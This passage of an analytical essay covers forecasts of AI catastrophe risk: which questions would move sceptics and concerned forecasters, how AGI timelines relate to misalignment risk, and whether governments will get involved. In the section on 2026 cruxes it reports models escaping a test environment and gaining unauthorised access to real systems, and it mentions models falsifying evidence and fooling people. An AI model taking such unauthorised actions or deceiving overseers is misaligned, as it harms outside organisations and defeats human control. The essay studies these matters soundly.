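
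The study uses logarithms instead, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk while a move from 15% to 18% is a modest revision. The shift from an old probability q to a new one p has the size

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the improvement in accuracy the person expects from using the new forecast instead of the old one, scored by the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happens. With base-10 logarithms, the drop to 6.2% has a size of 0.0536 and the rise to 29.7% a size of 0.0025. Weighting each by its chance gives the value of information:

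0.20 × 0.0536 + 0.80 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0127

We can judge the size of that number by comparing it with the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens, which is the most any question could be worth to this person. For someone who gives the catastrophe a 25% probability, the maximum is 0.244, so the crux is worth about 5% of that.

The matching sceptic starts at 1%. Their crux also has a 20% chance of occurring, and the forecast would rise to 3.37% if it occurred and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. The same steps give a value of 0.0023 out of a possible 0.0243, or about 9.5%. The sceptic's question is worth less than a fifth as much in absolute terms, but it resolves nearly twice the share of the sceptic's uncertainty.

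Neither of these people took part, but their figures illustrate a finding about the real participants. For each participant's own best question, the median share was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. Questions chosen for a whole group did worse. The best of those resolving by 2030 captured 2.4% for the median concerned participant and 1.2% for the median sceptic.

### Whether an answer would bring two people together

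Two people can learn a lot from the answer to a question and still disagree as much as before. So the study also calculated a *value of discrimination*, which is two people's current disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect once the question resolves. A positive value means they should expect the answer to reduce their disagreement.

The report illustrates a very good shared crux with an invented pair, Alice and Bob. Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and puts the chance of doom at 60%. Bob agrees that AGI would bring a 60% chance of doom but gives AGI only a 1% chance of arriving, so his overall figure is 1%. Their disagreement would vanish if AGI arrived and grow a little if it didn't. On the study's measure, they should expect finding out to reduce their disagreement by about 40%. We would find pairs like this if disagreement about risk were really disagreement about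 timelines.

The best crux for the real participants would do far less to reduce disagreement. It was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". This question would reduce disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

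For the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, the calculation goes like this. Blake, a sceptic, puts catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael puts it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the evaluator reports these abilities, Blake goes to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and the gap widens to 30.3. If no such report comes, Blake goes to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%, and it narrows to 19.2. Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The study combines these by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which comes to 22.2%:

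0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

Rosenberg and colleagues report that the most useful shared question would narrow the gap between the camps from 22.7 points to 21.5. They seem to have used the logarithmic measure, on which the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%, since taking 5.35% off 22.7 leaves 21.5. Either way, the reduction is about one point.

Even that point depends on whose probability is used for the weighting. With Yael's 31.5% in place of the combined figure, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as before. The narrowing comes entirely from Blake's lower estimate that the finding will happen. In general, if two people give an event the same chance, learning whether it happens can't reduce the expected gap between them in percentage points. A good shared crux needs people who disagree about whether the event will happen but agree about what it would mean.

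### Why so little hung on any one question

Few of the study's questions had both properties. The table gives the median answers to some of them, with the probability of catastrophe if the event happens and if it does not. The study took each median separately, so the figures in a row may not average out to a group's overall forecast.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
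|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Developer disables a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US requires testing before deployment | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
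| Enforced international pause of six months | 5% | 9% / 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 17% / 22.2% | 15% | 0.10% / 0.12% |
| War between major powers lasting a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |

The two camps disagreed more about compulsory testing in the United States than about almost anything else, at 80% against 10%, but the answer would not have changed the median person's view in either camp. The same was true of whether American economic growth would average 4% a year. Although people argue about both topics constantly, neither was a crux for these participants.

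The sceptics' low starting forecasts limit how far they could expect to move. Someone at 0.1% cannot give more than a 10% chance to any development that would take them above 1%, because a greater chance would already put their forecast above 0.1%. The median sceptic must therefore consider any such development unlikely. The period after 2030 matters too, since things could go well or badly in the remaining seventy years whatever happens in the first seven.

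Participants also disagreed about what events would mean, sometimes within the same camp. The one long-range question was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, and eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others reasoned that an economy growing that fast must have its AI under control. Concerned participants split similarly over the replication crux. Some would have worried more because dangerous abilities had come early, while others would have worried less because the evaluators had caught them.

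Like the town voters' recession forecasts, most of these conditional probabilities seem to reflect what participants would infer from an event rather than what they think it would cause. A participant who became more worried after hearing of new AI laws might think the laws helpful but conclude that something alarming must have prompted them.

The forecasts are also unstable. One question was about two successive AI disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant gave a 37% chance of existential catastrophe if this happened. When the group was asked again and given an hour to think, the median was 17%, with individual answers from 6% to 90%. The forecasts of government action were just as unstable. Asked quickly whether the United States would adopt at least four of twelve proposed AI policies, the concerned group said 65% and the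 sceptics 15%. On the longer version, which required five of the twelve, the concerned group said 36% and the sceptics 50%. With 11 people on each side, we shouldn't read much into the exact ranking of the questions.

The study also never asked for forecasts that supposed several events at once, so it doesn't show that ten such questions would together close half the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the events are presumably linked, since an evaluator is more likely to find power-seeking in a world where AI can write and deploy other AI. Learning the second fact after the first might change a forecast very little, or the two together might alarm a sceptic far more than either alone.

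The table offers thin evidence on pairings that the surveys missed. Two groups whose risk forecasts differed more than a hundredfold gave similar chances of an enforced international pause (5% and 3%) and of a safety body that included the United States and China (25% and 15%). We can't calculate a correlation from medians of 22 people chosen for their extreme views. Still, if views on risk and on international coordination were closely linked, we would expect to see it in this sample.

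### What the camps shared and where they parted

The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. AI counted as "powerful" if a panel of economists judged that it exceeded human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. So a person can think something like AGI is very likely this century and still put the chance of existential catastrophe at one in a thousand.

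The two camps agree less than this suggests, because 2030 and 2095 both count as "by 2100". They disagreed widely about nearer and more dramatic developments. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance of that 15% year of growth by 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2%, and every sceptic's answer was lower than every concerned participant's. Participants were also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

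The sceptics expected centuries to pass between AI that outperforms people at most mental work and AI that runs the world. They thought many important tasks would still need people and that robotics would lag behind reasoning. They also gave a 20% chance that societies would build powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Much of the two groups' apparent disagreement about timelines is about what happens after AGI, so asking only for an AGI date would have missed it.

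The participants also forecast a wider set of bad outcomes, which covered extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human well-being.

| One of the bad outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. Asking about a wider set of outcomes by 2100 cuts that ratio to less than five, and dropping the deadline as well cuts it to 1.3. The gap in percentage points first grows from 20 to 27 and then falls to 10, but the deadline clearly matters on either measure. Any question about catastrophe "by 2100" is partly about timing, so its wording builds in some correlation between dates and risk.

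Timing doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Of all the outcomes, the two groups differed most on whether powerful AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, which the concerned group put at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%. The sceptics thought AI could develop goals that led it to kill everyone, but saw no compelling reason to think such goals were more likely than others. They thought it more likely than the concerned group did that people would use AI to cause great misery, for example through a global surveillance state (4% against 2%). Rosenberg and colleagues also trace part of the dispute to broader worldviews, such as how far to trust long theoretical arguments.

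### Whose change of mind would count

Among the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative one for each camp was about the views of its own kind of expert. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would, by 2030, put the risk of AI-caused extinction at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic's risk estimate would go to 1%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their estimates of existential catastrophe had halved. If so, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%.

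The median sceptic would have learned nothing if alignment researchers had changed their minds, while the concerned group would have learned something from a change among the superforecasters, though much less than from one among the researchers. One sceptic, Gus, said that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and that he would want to know why they had changed their minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple conformity. They think it more likely that participants took a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. Even so, the question is a poor shared crux. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would go to 15% if the alignment researchers became less worried and to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, would not move either way. Both think the researchers probably won't become less worried, so they should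 expect to end up further apart, with their disagreement growing by about 10% on the logarithmic measure. No other question resolving by 2030 was as divisive.

### The cruxes in 2026

AI has already met the condition in one of the forecasting questions. Participants forecast whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the open problems on David Hilbert's list, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem, which Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance, which was closer than the concerned group's 10%. But such a solution would not have settled the argument about risk in this group, because the median sceptic had said it would make no difference and the median concerned participant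 would have become only slightly less worried.

The incidents of summer 2026 bear more directly on the replication crux. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In September, Infosecurity Magazine reported a fourth Claude case, which Anthropic's automated search of 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

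The crux requires an evaluator to conclude that models can acquire resources, copy themselves and evade deactivation. Breaking into a real system, as happened in these incidents, has some bearing on the first ability but doesn't show the other two. Both camps could also find support in the circumstances. Anthropic explained in its September assessment that testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected them. The company judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

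A sceptic can say that the models were doing an assigned job with the usual safeguards switched off. A concerned reader can answer that recklessness about whether a target is real is the kind of fault to worry about. The sceptic's defence is weaker in a separate case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online.

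The sceptics had also given a high rating to the question about a developer disabling an expensive AI system after it sought power. That question lists autonomous hacking as a qualifying behaviour, so the incidents might meet the first of its two conditions. The second is that the developer disables or destroys the model in response, and changing the test arrangements would not be enough.

For most pairs, the replication crux was expected to narrow disagreement if years passed in which AI kept improving but no evaluator found the dangerous abilities. METR's results make such years look less likely than they did in 2023. In November 2026 METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of tasks AI completes half the time, mostly in software work, was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for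 public models. Long software tasks differ from self-replication but require some of the same skills. If an evaluator reports all three abilities, Blake and Yael's figures imply that both will be more worried and that the gap between them will grow to 30 points.

Another problem is that the crux depends on what an evaluator concludes. If the evaluator reports no danger, that is reassuring only if it could have detected some. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. But it wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. That gives concerned participants less reason to relax if 2030 arrives and no evaluator has reported danger.

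The wording may also cause trouble, because two evaluators could resolve the question differently for the same model. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the forum LessWrong argued that one version of the criteria would be much harder to meet than the rest, because leading models run on specialised hardware and a human would need a team of engineers to do the same.

Christiano, one of the five alignment researchers, has given no sign of becoming less worried. His three-year estimate for loss of control covers a broader event than the study's, but it is hard to reconcile with a halved forecast. If he hasn't halved his estimate by 2030, three of the other four would need to have halved theirs to meet the condition. If the condition isn't met, Riley's forecast rises to 33.8% and Claire's stays the same.

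## How timelines bear on misalignment risk

Early dates and high risk estimates might go together simply because AI really would be more dangerous if it came early. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives reasons to think early arrival would increase the risk and reasons to think it would reduce it. The paper is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

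### Why an early arrival could be more dangerous

The most obvious reason shorter timelines would raise misalignment risk is that they leave less time for alignment research. McAleese guesses that ASI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He chose a figure between 90%, which might be right if nobody had done any alignment research, and the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for this century, which assumes a serious effort to reduce the risk. He then assumes that each year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. On these assumptions, the risk is 45% if ASI arrives in 2027 and 32% if it arrives in 2040.

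McAleese calls these numbers very uncertain, and the straight line is also a guess. Progress might slow if researchers make the easiest gains first, or speed up as the field grows. AI could also do much of the work. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find the answer while rapidly improving themselves. If they do, years of research might fit into months, and calendar time would be a poor measure of progress on safety. Zvi has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company builds it in 2027.

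Institutions also need time to build good security. Christiano worries about theft, so he wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He argues that if China stole a superintelligence partway through its development, the companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. If superintelligence arrived early, this danger could be worse, even if the timing made no difference to alignment research.

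People who expect AGI soon often also expect a fast takeoff, which would leave little time to notice and correct a failure. An early date doesn't cause a fast takeoff, but both predictions can come from believing in a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving AI research without more chips or much new data. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes this as a feedback loop that might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance in the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives it more than 50%, and Erdil calls this the main difference between them.

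The loop is therefore a common cause of the date and the speed. As Noahpinion observes, almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco centres on this kind of event, so people there may seldom consider the two separately. But someone can expect an early date without expecting high speed. Narayanan, the commentator who rules out doom, expects self-improvement soon but told Shapira that he doesn't believe it is that powerful.

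### Why an early arrival could be safer

McAleese also worries about a *hardware overhang*, an abundance of cheap and powerful chips for running AI. Once chips are good enough for ASI, they get cheaper every year, so more groups can build it. In the worst case, anyone could build ASI on a personal computer. Small teams might not be able to afford safety staff. If there were more developers, they would probably also race harder, find it harder to agree on limits and be harder for regulators to monitor.

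*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how much of the spare computing capacity the AI industry has already taken up. Before ChatGPT, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI. The world's supply of AI computing has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Building a leading model now costs billions of dollars, and only five companies had spent that much by the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of the others.

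AGI arriving now would therefore come from a few large, visible companies, as McAleese would prefer. But having few developers hasn't prevented a race; according to the same essay, everyone in the industry feels they are in one. The overhang argument also depends on what causes a delay. The surplus would grow if governments stopped research on algorithms while chip factories kept running, but a chip shortage could delay AGI without creating any surplus.

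If AGI arrives early, it might also work much like the systems that researchers already study. McAleese points out that safety experiments on today's methods are more likely to apply to ASI if it comes soon. Patel's recent writing gives two reasons for doubt. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that if an AI that learns as people do were close, companies' approach of training models on tasks with checkable answers would be doomed. So AGI could come early but from an unfamiliar method. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. Even if the first automated researchers work like today's models, the systems they build a year later might not.

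Even if AGI does resemble today's AI, people disagree about whether that is good news. Erdil and Kokotajlo disputed, among other things, how much it matters that current systems mostly seem nice. Patel told the economist Tyler Cowen in an October 2026 interview that a takeover is "very plausible" if future systems are as willing as today's to falsify evidence, fool people and attack other institutions to score well (quoted by the conservative site Hot Air in *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?*, 2026).

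McAleese's last reason for haste is that an aligned ASI could help to prevent dangers other than AI, so delay leaves humanity exposed to them for longer. He finds that the risk from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar threats accumulates at only about 0.003 percentage points a year, roughly 300 times less than the risk a year of alignment research would remove. New technologies such as engineered pathogens are more dangerous, and Ord's estimates for them add up to about 8% over the century. McAleese therefore thinks hurrying might reduce total risk if those dangers are larger than AI's or growing. But 8% spread evenly over a hundred years is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, so his own figures favour delay unless much of that danger falls within the next few years or research reduces the risk from AI far more slowly than he supposes.

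### Lifland's forecast by arrival date

In September 2022 Eli Lifland, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, tried to quantify the combined effect. In *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022), he asked people for their probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of five periods, and gave his own answers. One reader pointed out that he hadn't defined AGI.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Risk if it arrives then | Contribution to total risk |
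|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65 points |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8 points |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4 points |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5 points |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1 points |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **50.45%** |

The risk falls slowly because Lifland saw three ways to avoid catastrophe, and extra time clearly helps with only one of them. He gave a 10% chance that alignment would turn out to be fairly easy, in which case the date hardly matters. He gave a 20% chance to solving it through hard technical work, where extra years would help build up the field, though they might not mean more time with powerful systems to study. He gave another 20% to technical work with strong help from governance. More time might bring more warning shots (alarming but survivable accidents), but the companies or countries in the lead by then might also care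 less about alignment. He thought delay would help this route slightly overall, but he wasn't sure.

If we keep Lifland's risk estimate for each period and change only the dates, someone certain that AGI will arrive between 2025 and 2030 gets a total risk of 60%, and someone certain that it will arrive after 2060 gets 45%. No change of dates could bring the total below 45%, so on this model timing alone can't explain why one person estimates the risk at 0.1% and another at 25%.

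Lifland's answers varied less with the date than most people's. Of the 37 people who estimated the risk both for arrival in 2025 to 2030 and for arrival after 2060 (counting two apparent duplicates once), 35 gave a lower figure for the later period. The median drop was 38 points, compared with Lifland's 15. The respondents were self-selected readers of two online forums, so they don't represent experts in general.

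They disagreed even more when the date was the same, with answers ranging from 3% to 99% for AGI arriving between 2025 and 2030. Timing could in principle explain a much wider gap on McAleese's straight line than on Lifland's table, because McAleese's risk reaches zero in about 2072, so someone sure that ASI will come later would see almost no danger. But late timelines don't explain the sceptics' views in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment very well, since the median sceptic would put the risk at only 1% even if the replication crux came true by 2030.

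The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the correlation that timing should produce. Around 2030, Lifland's risk estimate falls by about two-thirds of a point for each year the date moves later. If everyone at the February 2026 summit had shared that slope, a typical four-year difference in dates would have changed their risk estimates by less than three points, and the correlation would have been about −0.11. McAleese's slope of one point a year gives −0.17. The actual correlation of −0.25 is somewhat stronger, but with 59 people it is compatible with either.

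### Supposing a date and supposing a theory

A commenter on the thread, almost certainly Kokotajlo, had often said that if Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano were right about timelines, "we're probably OK". Both then expected AGI much later than he did. But when he supposed that AGI would arrive in 2042, about when Cotra expected it, he was surprised that his risk estimate was higher than that remark implied.

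He argued that one can suppose AGI will arrive late without supposing that the people who expect this are right about AI. If AGI arrived in 2042, Cotra might have been right all along, or AGI might have been easy to build but delayed by something unusual. For example, a frightening accident in 2025 might lead to a 15-year ban, until North Korea builds AGI anyway. He thought such worlds more dangerous than the one Cotra expected, because AI would be cheaper to make, there would be more overhang and takeoff would be faster.

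Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a person has two theories. If AGI is hard to build, it has a 30% chance of arriving around 2042 and carries a 30% risk. If it is easy, it should come much sooner, so there is only a 5% chance that something delays it until 2042, and the risk is 70%. This person thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is hard:

P(hard, given arrival in 2042) = (0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 60%

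Risk, given arrival in 2042 = 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 46%

Supposing that AGI is hard would have given 30%. A second person who agrees with all these figures but puts the chance that AGI is hard at 80% would estimate the risk at 32% for the same arrival date. The two give different answers even though they agree about how dangerous AI would be under each theory. So some of the spread in the thread's answers may reflect different explanations for a late arrival.

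The late arrival of superintelligence could even be a bad sign, because misalignment may be part of the cause. Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed the idea that misalignment will slow AI's self-improvement. If AI systems that cheat or mislead their developers make poor researchers, worlds with severe misalignment would tend to reach superintelligence later.

Lifland's table is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a pause. The drop from 60% to 50% between the second and fourth rows combines the benefits of extra time with what AGI's late arrival would imply about AI. A long pause would also create something like the commenter's odd world, in which people could have built AGI but held back. Whether that world is safer depends on what they do with the time and whether chips accumulate during the pause.

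### People whose dates moved

If timelines drive views on risk, people who change their timelines should change their risk estimates too. Lifland is a good test because his 2022 table shows how far his risk estimate should move. That year, he gave AGI a 9% chance of arriving before 2030. Zvi reports that by November 2026 Lifland had moved his median for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 and was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months.

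On the old table, putting all the probability on AGI arriving in 2025–2030 raises the total risk by only about ten percentage points. But the risk from AGI arriving before 2030 rises elevenfold, from 5.45 points to 60. Someone who comes to expect AGI sooner can therefore sound far more alarmed, and have good reason to act sooner, even though their estimate of the overall danger has changed fairly little.

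Patel shortened his timelines within a few months. The notes to an earlier interview on the Limitless Podcast put his estimate at a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics and because he thinks AI research offers similar problems with checkable answers.

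He expressed his worry about takeover in the Cowen interview, a month before that essay, but he was already telling Cowen that AI would match people across all cognitive domains in a couple of years. So his short timelines and his concern date from the same period. But he based his dates on what AI can do and his fear on how it behaves, which would be a problem whenever AGI arrived. An early date makes the fear more pressing because it leaves less time to correct the behaviour. One experience may also have produced both changes, since in 2026 he was watching models become much more capable and misbehave in serious ways.

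There is less evidence about Patel's policy views. In November he discussed with the hosts of The Long Game what it would take for the United States and China to agree on limits. In his notes on the Erdil debate, he summarised his guests' agreement that "we should stop antagonizing China" if making superintelligence go well will need a global treaty. Neither source gives his earlier position, so they don't show that his new timelines changed his policy views.

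Erdil's forecasts have moved further than Patel's. In 2023, *AI Timelines* put his median for AI that could automate 99% of fully remote jobs at 40 years away, compared with 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo. He later appeared on an episode of Patel's podcast that opened with an argument that AGI would take another three decades. His median for full automation is now 2040. Since automating everything is harder than automating remote work, his forecast has probably moved more than 20 years earlier.

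Erdil is still much calmer than Kokotajlo, who thinks that misaligned AI will probably be in charge within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. Some of the difference must come from timing. Suppose the two agreed that an intelligence explosion would bring a 60% chance of losing control. If Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosion in the next three years at 50% and Erdil put it at 20%, their risks of losing control over that period would be 30% and 12%. But someone who expects full automation by 2040 still faces most of that danger, only later. To be much less worried about the long run as well, Erdil would have to think that a later arrival is safer or that AI is less likely to turn on people.

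Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how well AI systems that outnumber and outthink people would treat them. Patel identifies this as another important crux, separate from timelines. In an Epoch AI podcast with his former colleague Matthew Barnett, Erdil had also moved away from the idea of a single AGI that brings either utopia or doom, towards a picture of economic forces and many decentralised agents. A person can hold that view whatever timeline they expect.

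The disagreement matters less for policy than one might expect. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but Patel reports that both men considered the gap between 20% and 50% fairly small and want a plan for how AI might transform the world.

### Risk estimates from 2021 to 2026

If an early arrival were much more dangerous, published risk estimates should have risen as timelines shortened. In 2021, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI, surveyed people who worked on long-term AI questions. The 44 respondents gave a median 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median risk estimate at the February 2026 summit was 25%.

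Timelines had shortened a good deal in between. In 2022 McAleese cited a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of a 50% chance of AGI by 2041, while the summit's median was 2033. Those two dates are based on different definitions of AGI, and the risk questions also differ. The 2021 question set no deadline and covered only misaligned AI, while the summit's covered catastrophes from any cause this century.

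Differences between samples could also hide a rise. The median in 2021 was 70% among respondents from MIRI but 26% among those who named another employer. Another survey at about the same time, with 75 respondents and far fewer from MIRI, found a median of 10%, even though its question also covered deliberate misuse of AI. Comparing the summit with that survey would suggest risk estimates more than doubled, while comparing it with the MIRI researcher's survey suggests a slight fall.

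In Lifland's table, moving AGI from the 2040s to the 2030s adds five points of risk, a change that surveys this small couldn't reliably detect anyway. If answers in both years varied as widely as they did at the summit, the difference between the averages of 44 and 59 people would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of about five points. A much larger effect, like the 38-point drop among the thread's readers, would be easier to detect, but only if similar people had answered the same question in each survey.

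Following the same people over time avoids the sampling problem. Christiano's risk estimate of roughly 50% hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, although his timelines became much shorter. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment even became slightly less worried in the spring of 2023, just after GPT-4 came out.

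## How timelines and risk bear on government involvement and international coordination

The sooner AGI arrives, the less time governments have to prepare for it. Some people who expect it soon think companies will have built it before any new law takes effect, while others expect rapid progress to alarm governments into acting much faster than usual. Beliefs about misalignment also affect what people think a state would gain by building advanced AI before its rivals.

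### Would early AGI leave governments out or draw them in?

Short timelines are a reason to expect less government involvement, because laws take a long time to make. Campaigners have to win over the public, since politicians rarely act until voters care. Legislators then have to agree on a text, and a regulator has to write rules and hire people who can enforce them. A treaty takes longer still, because several governments must go through all this and also agree on how to check up on one another. So if AGI is only a few years away, it will probably come from a company already working on it, under rules the company has largely set for itself.

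The case for more government involvement starts with military power. If AI improves suddenly, officials may see it as a weapon that a rival could get first. National security agencies can then respond with orders, contracts and secrecy, without waiting for a legislature. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has compared the military advantage of superintelligence with that of nuclear weapons. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites Aschenbrenner as an advocate of a national race and the recommendation as a sign that the idea was gaining influence.

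American policy in 2026 partly supports each side. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy from January which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon to get leading models to soldiers and intelligence analysts sooner. Yet none of the main proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI has become law. Someone with short timelines could therefore predict, without contradiction, a great deal of military adoption and very little regulation. A survey that asked only about "government involvement" would not distinguish between the two.

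The government can also act while legislation is slow. Hamza Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that, at an event, he said Congress was even slower than usual and urged people to look for what the executive could do with its existing powers. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, which relies on existing consumer-protection law, is an example.

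Government involvement can also affect timelines. A crash programme would probably bring AGI forward, and strict licensing would delay it, so someone who expects a national project has a reason to expect AGI sooner, even if timelines have no effect on what governments do. Officials may also react more to the speed of progress than to when it happens, so a sudden leap in 2040 might prompt the same rushed response as one in 2027.

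### A forecast from 2022

A forum post written in late 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, laid out the argument for less government involvement. It compared a world where AGI arrives before 2030 with one where it arrives later, and gave a confidence level for each claim.

| Claim in the 2022 post | Confidence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030: an organisation already trying to build AGI will be the one to do it | 85% | On course, since the leading developers all existed in 2022 |
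| Before 2030: national policy won't have strong positive effects | 70% | Mostly right so far for the United States |
| After 2030: some governments will be in the race | 80% | Governments took an interest early, but companies still build the leading models |
| After 2030: more companies will be in the race | 90% | Costs have kept the leading group small |
| After 2030: China is more likely to lead | 85% | China is still behind, but the gap has narrowed |

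We can't properly judge these claims until AGI arrives or 2030 passes, but we can check the assumptions behind them. The paper described OpenAI or DeepMind as most likely to succeed and didn't mention Anthropic, which is now among the leaders. It also considered it plausible that more than 50 companies would be in the race by 2030. By mid-2026, only five had spent enough to build a leading model.

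The writers also thought that winning enough public support for strong American action would probably take more than seven years. Public concern grew much faster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling from October 2025 in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Less than a year after the post, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government. But President Trump's orders have put removing barriers ahead of adding restrictions, so the early action didn't lead to lasting rules. The seven-year estimate has held up less well than one writer's prediction in the comments that once an issue attracts attention, governments do the least that will satisfy voters and other interested parties.

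A reader objected that no government would leave such a powerful technology alone. The reader compared AI with cyber weapons, where people in the 1990s expected the private sector to lead but states now direct the largest attacks. The Pentagon's plans for AI fit that comparison well. China has also moved faster than the post's division at 2030 suggests. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an estimate from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 17 points in 2023 to about 3.

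The post's advice is harder to check than its predictions. The 80% it gave to "beware of large-scale coordination efforts" was the probability that this advice would matter more if AGI came before 2030 than if it came later. The post also advised, with 60% confidence, against publicising the risks of AGI, in case publicity drew governments into the race. That advice was meant only for a time when governments knew little about AGI, which is no longer the case.

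### How the risk of losing control changes a race

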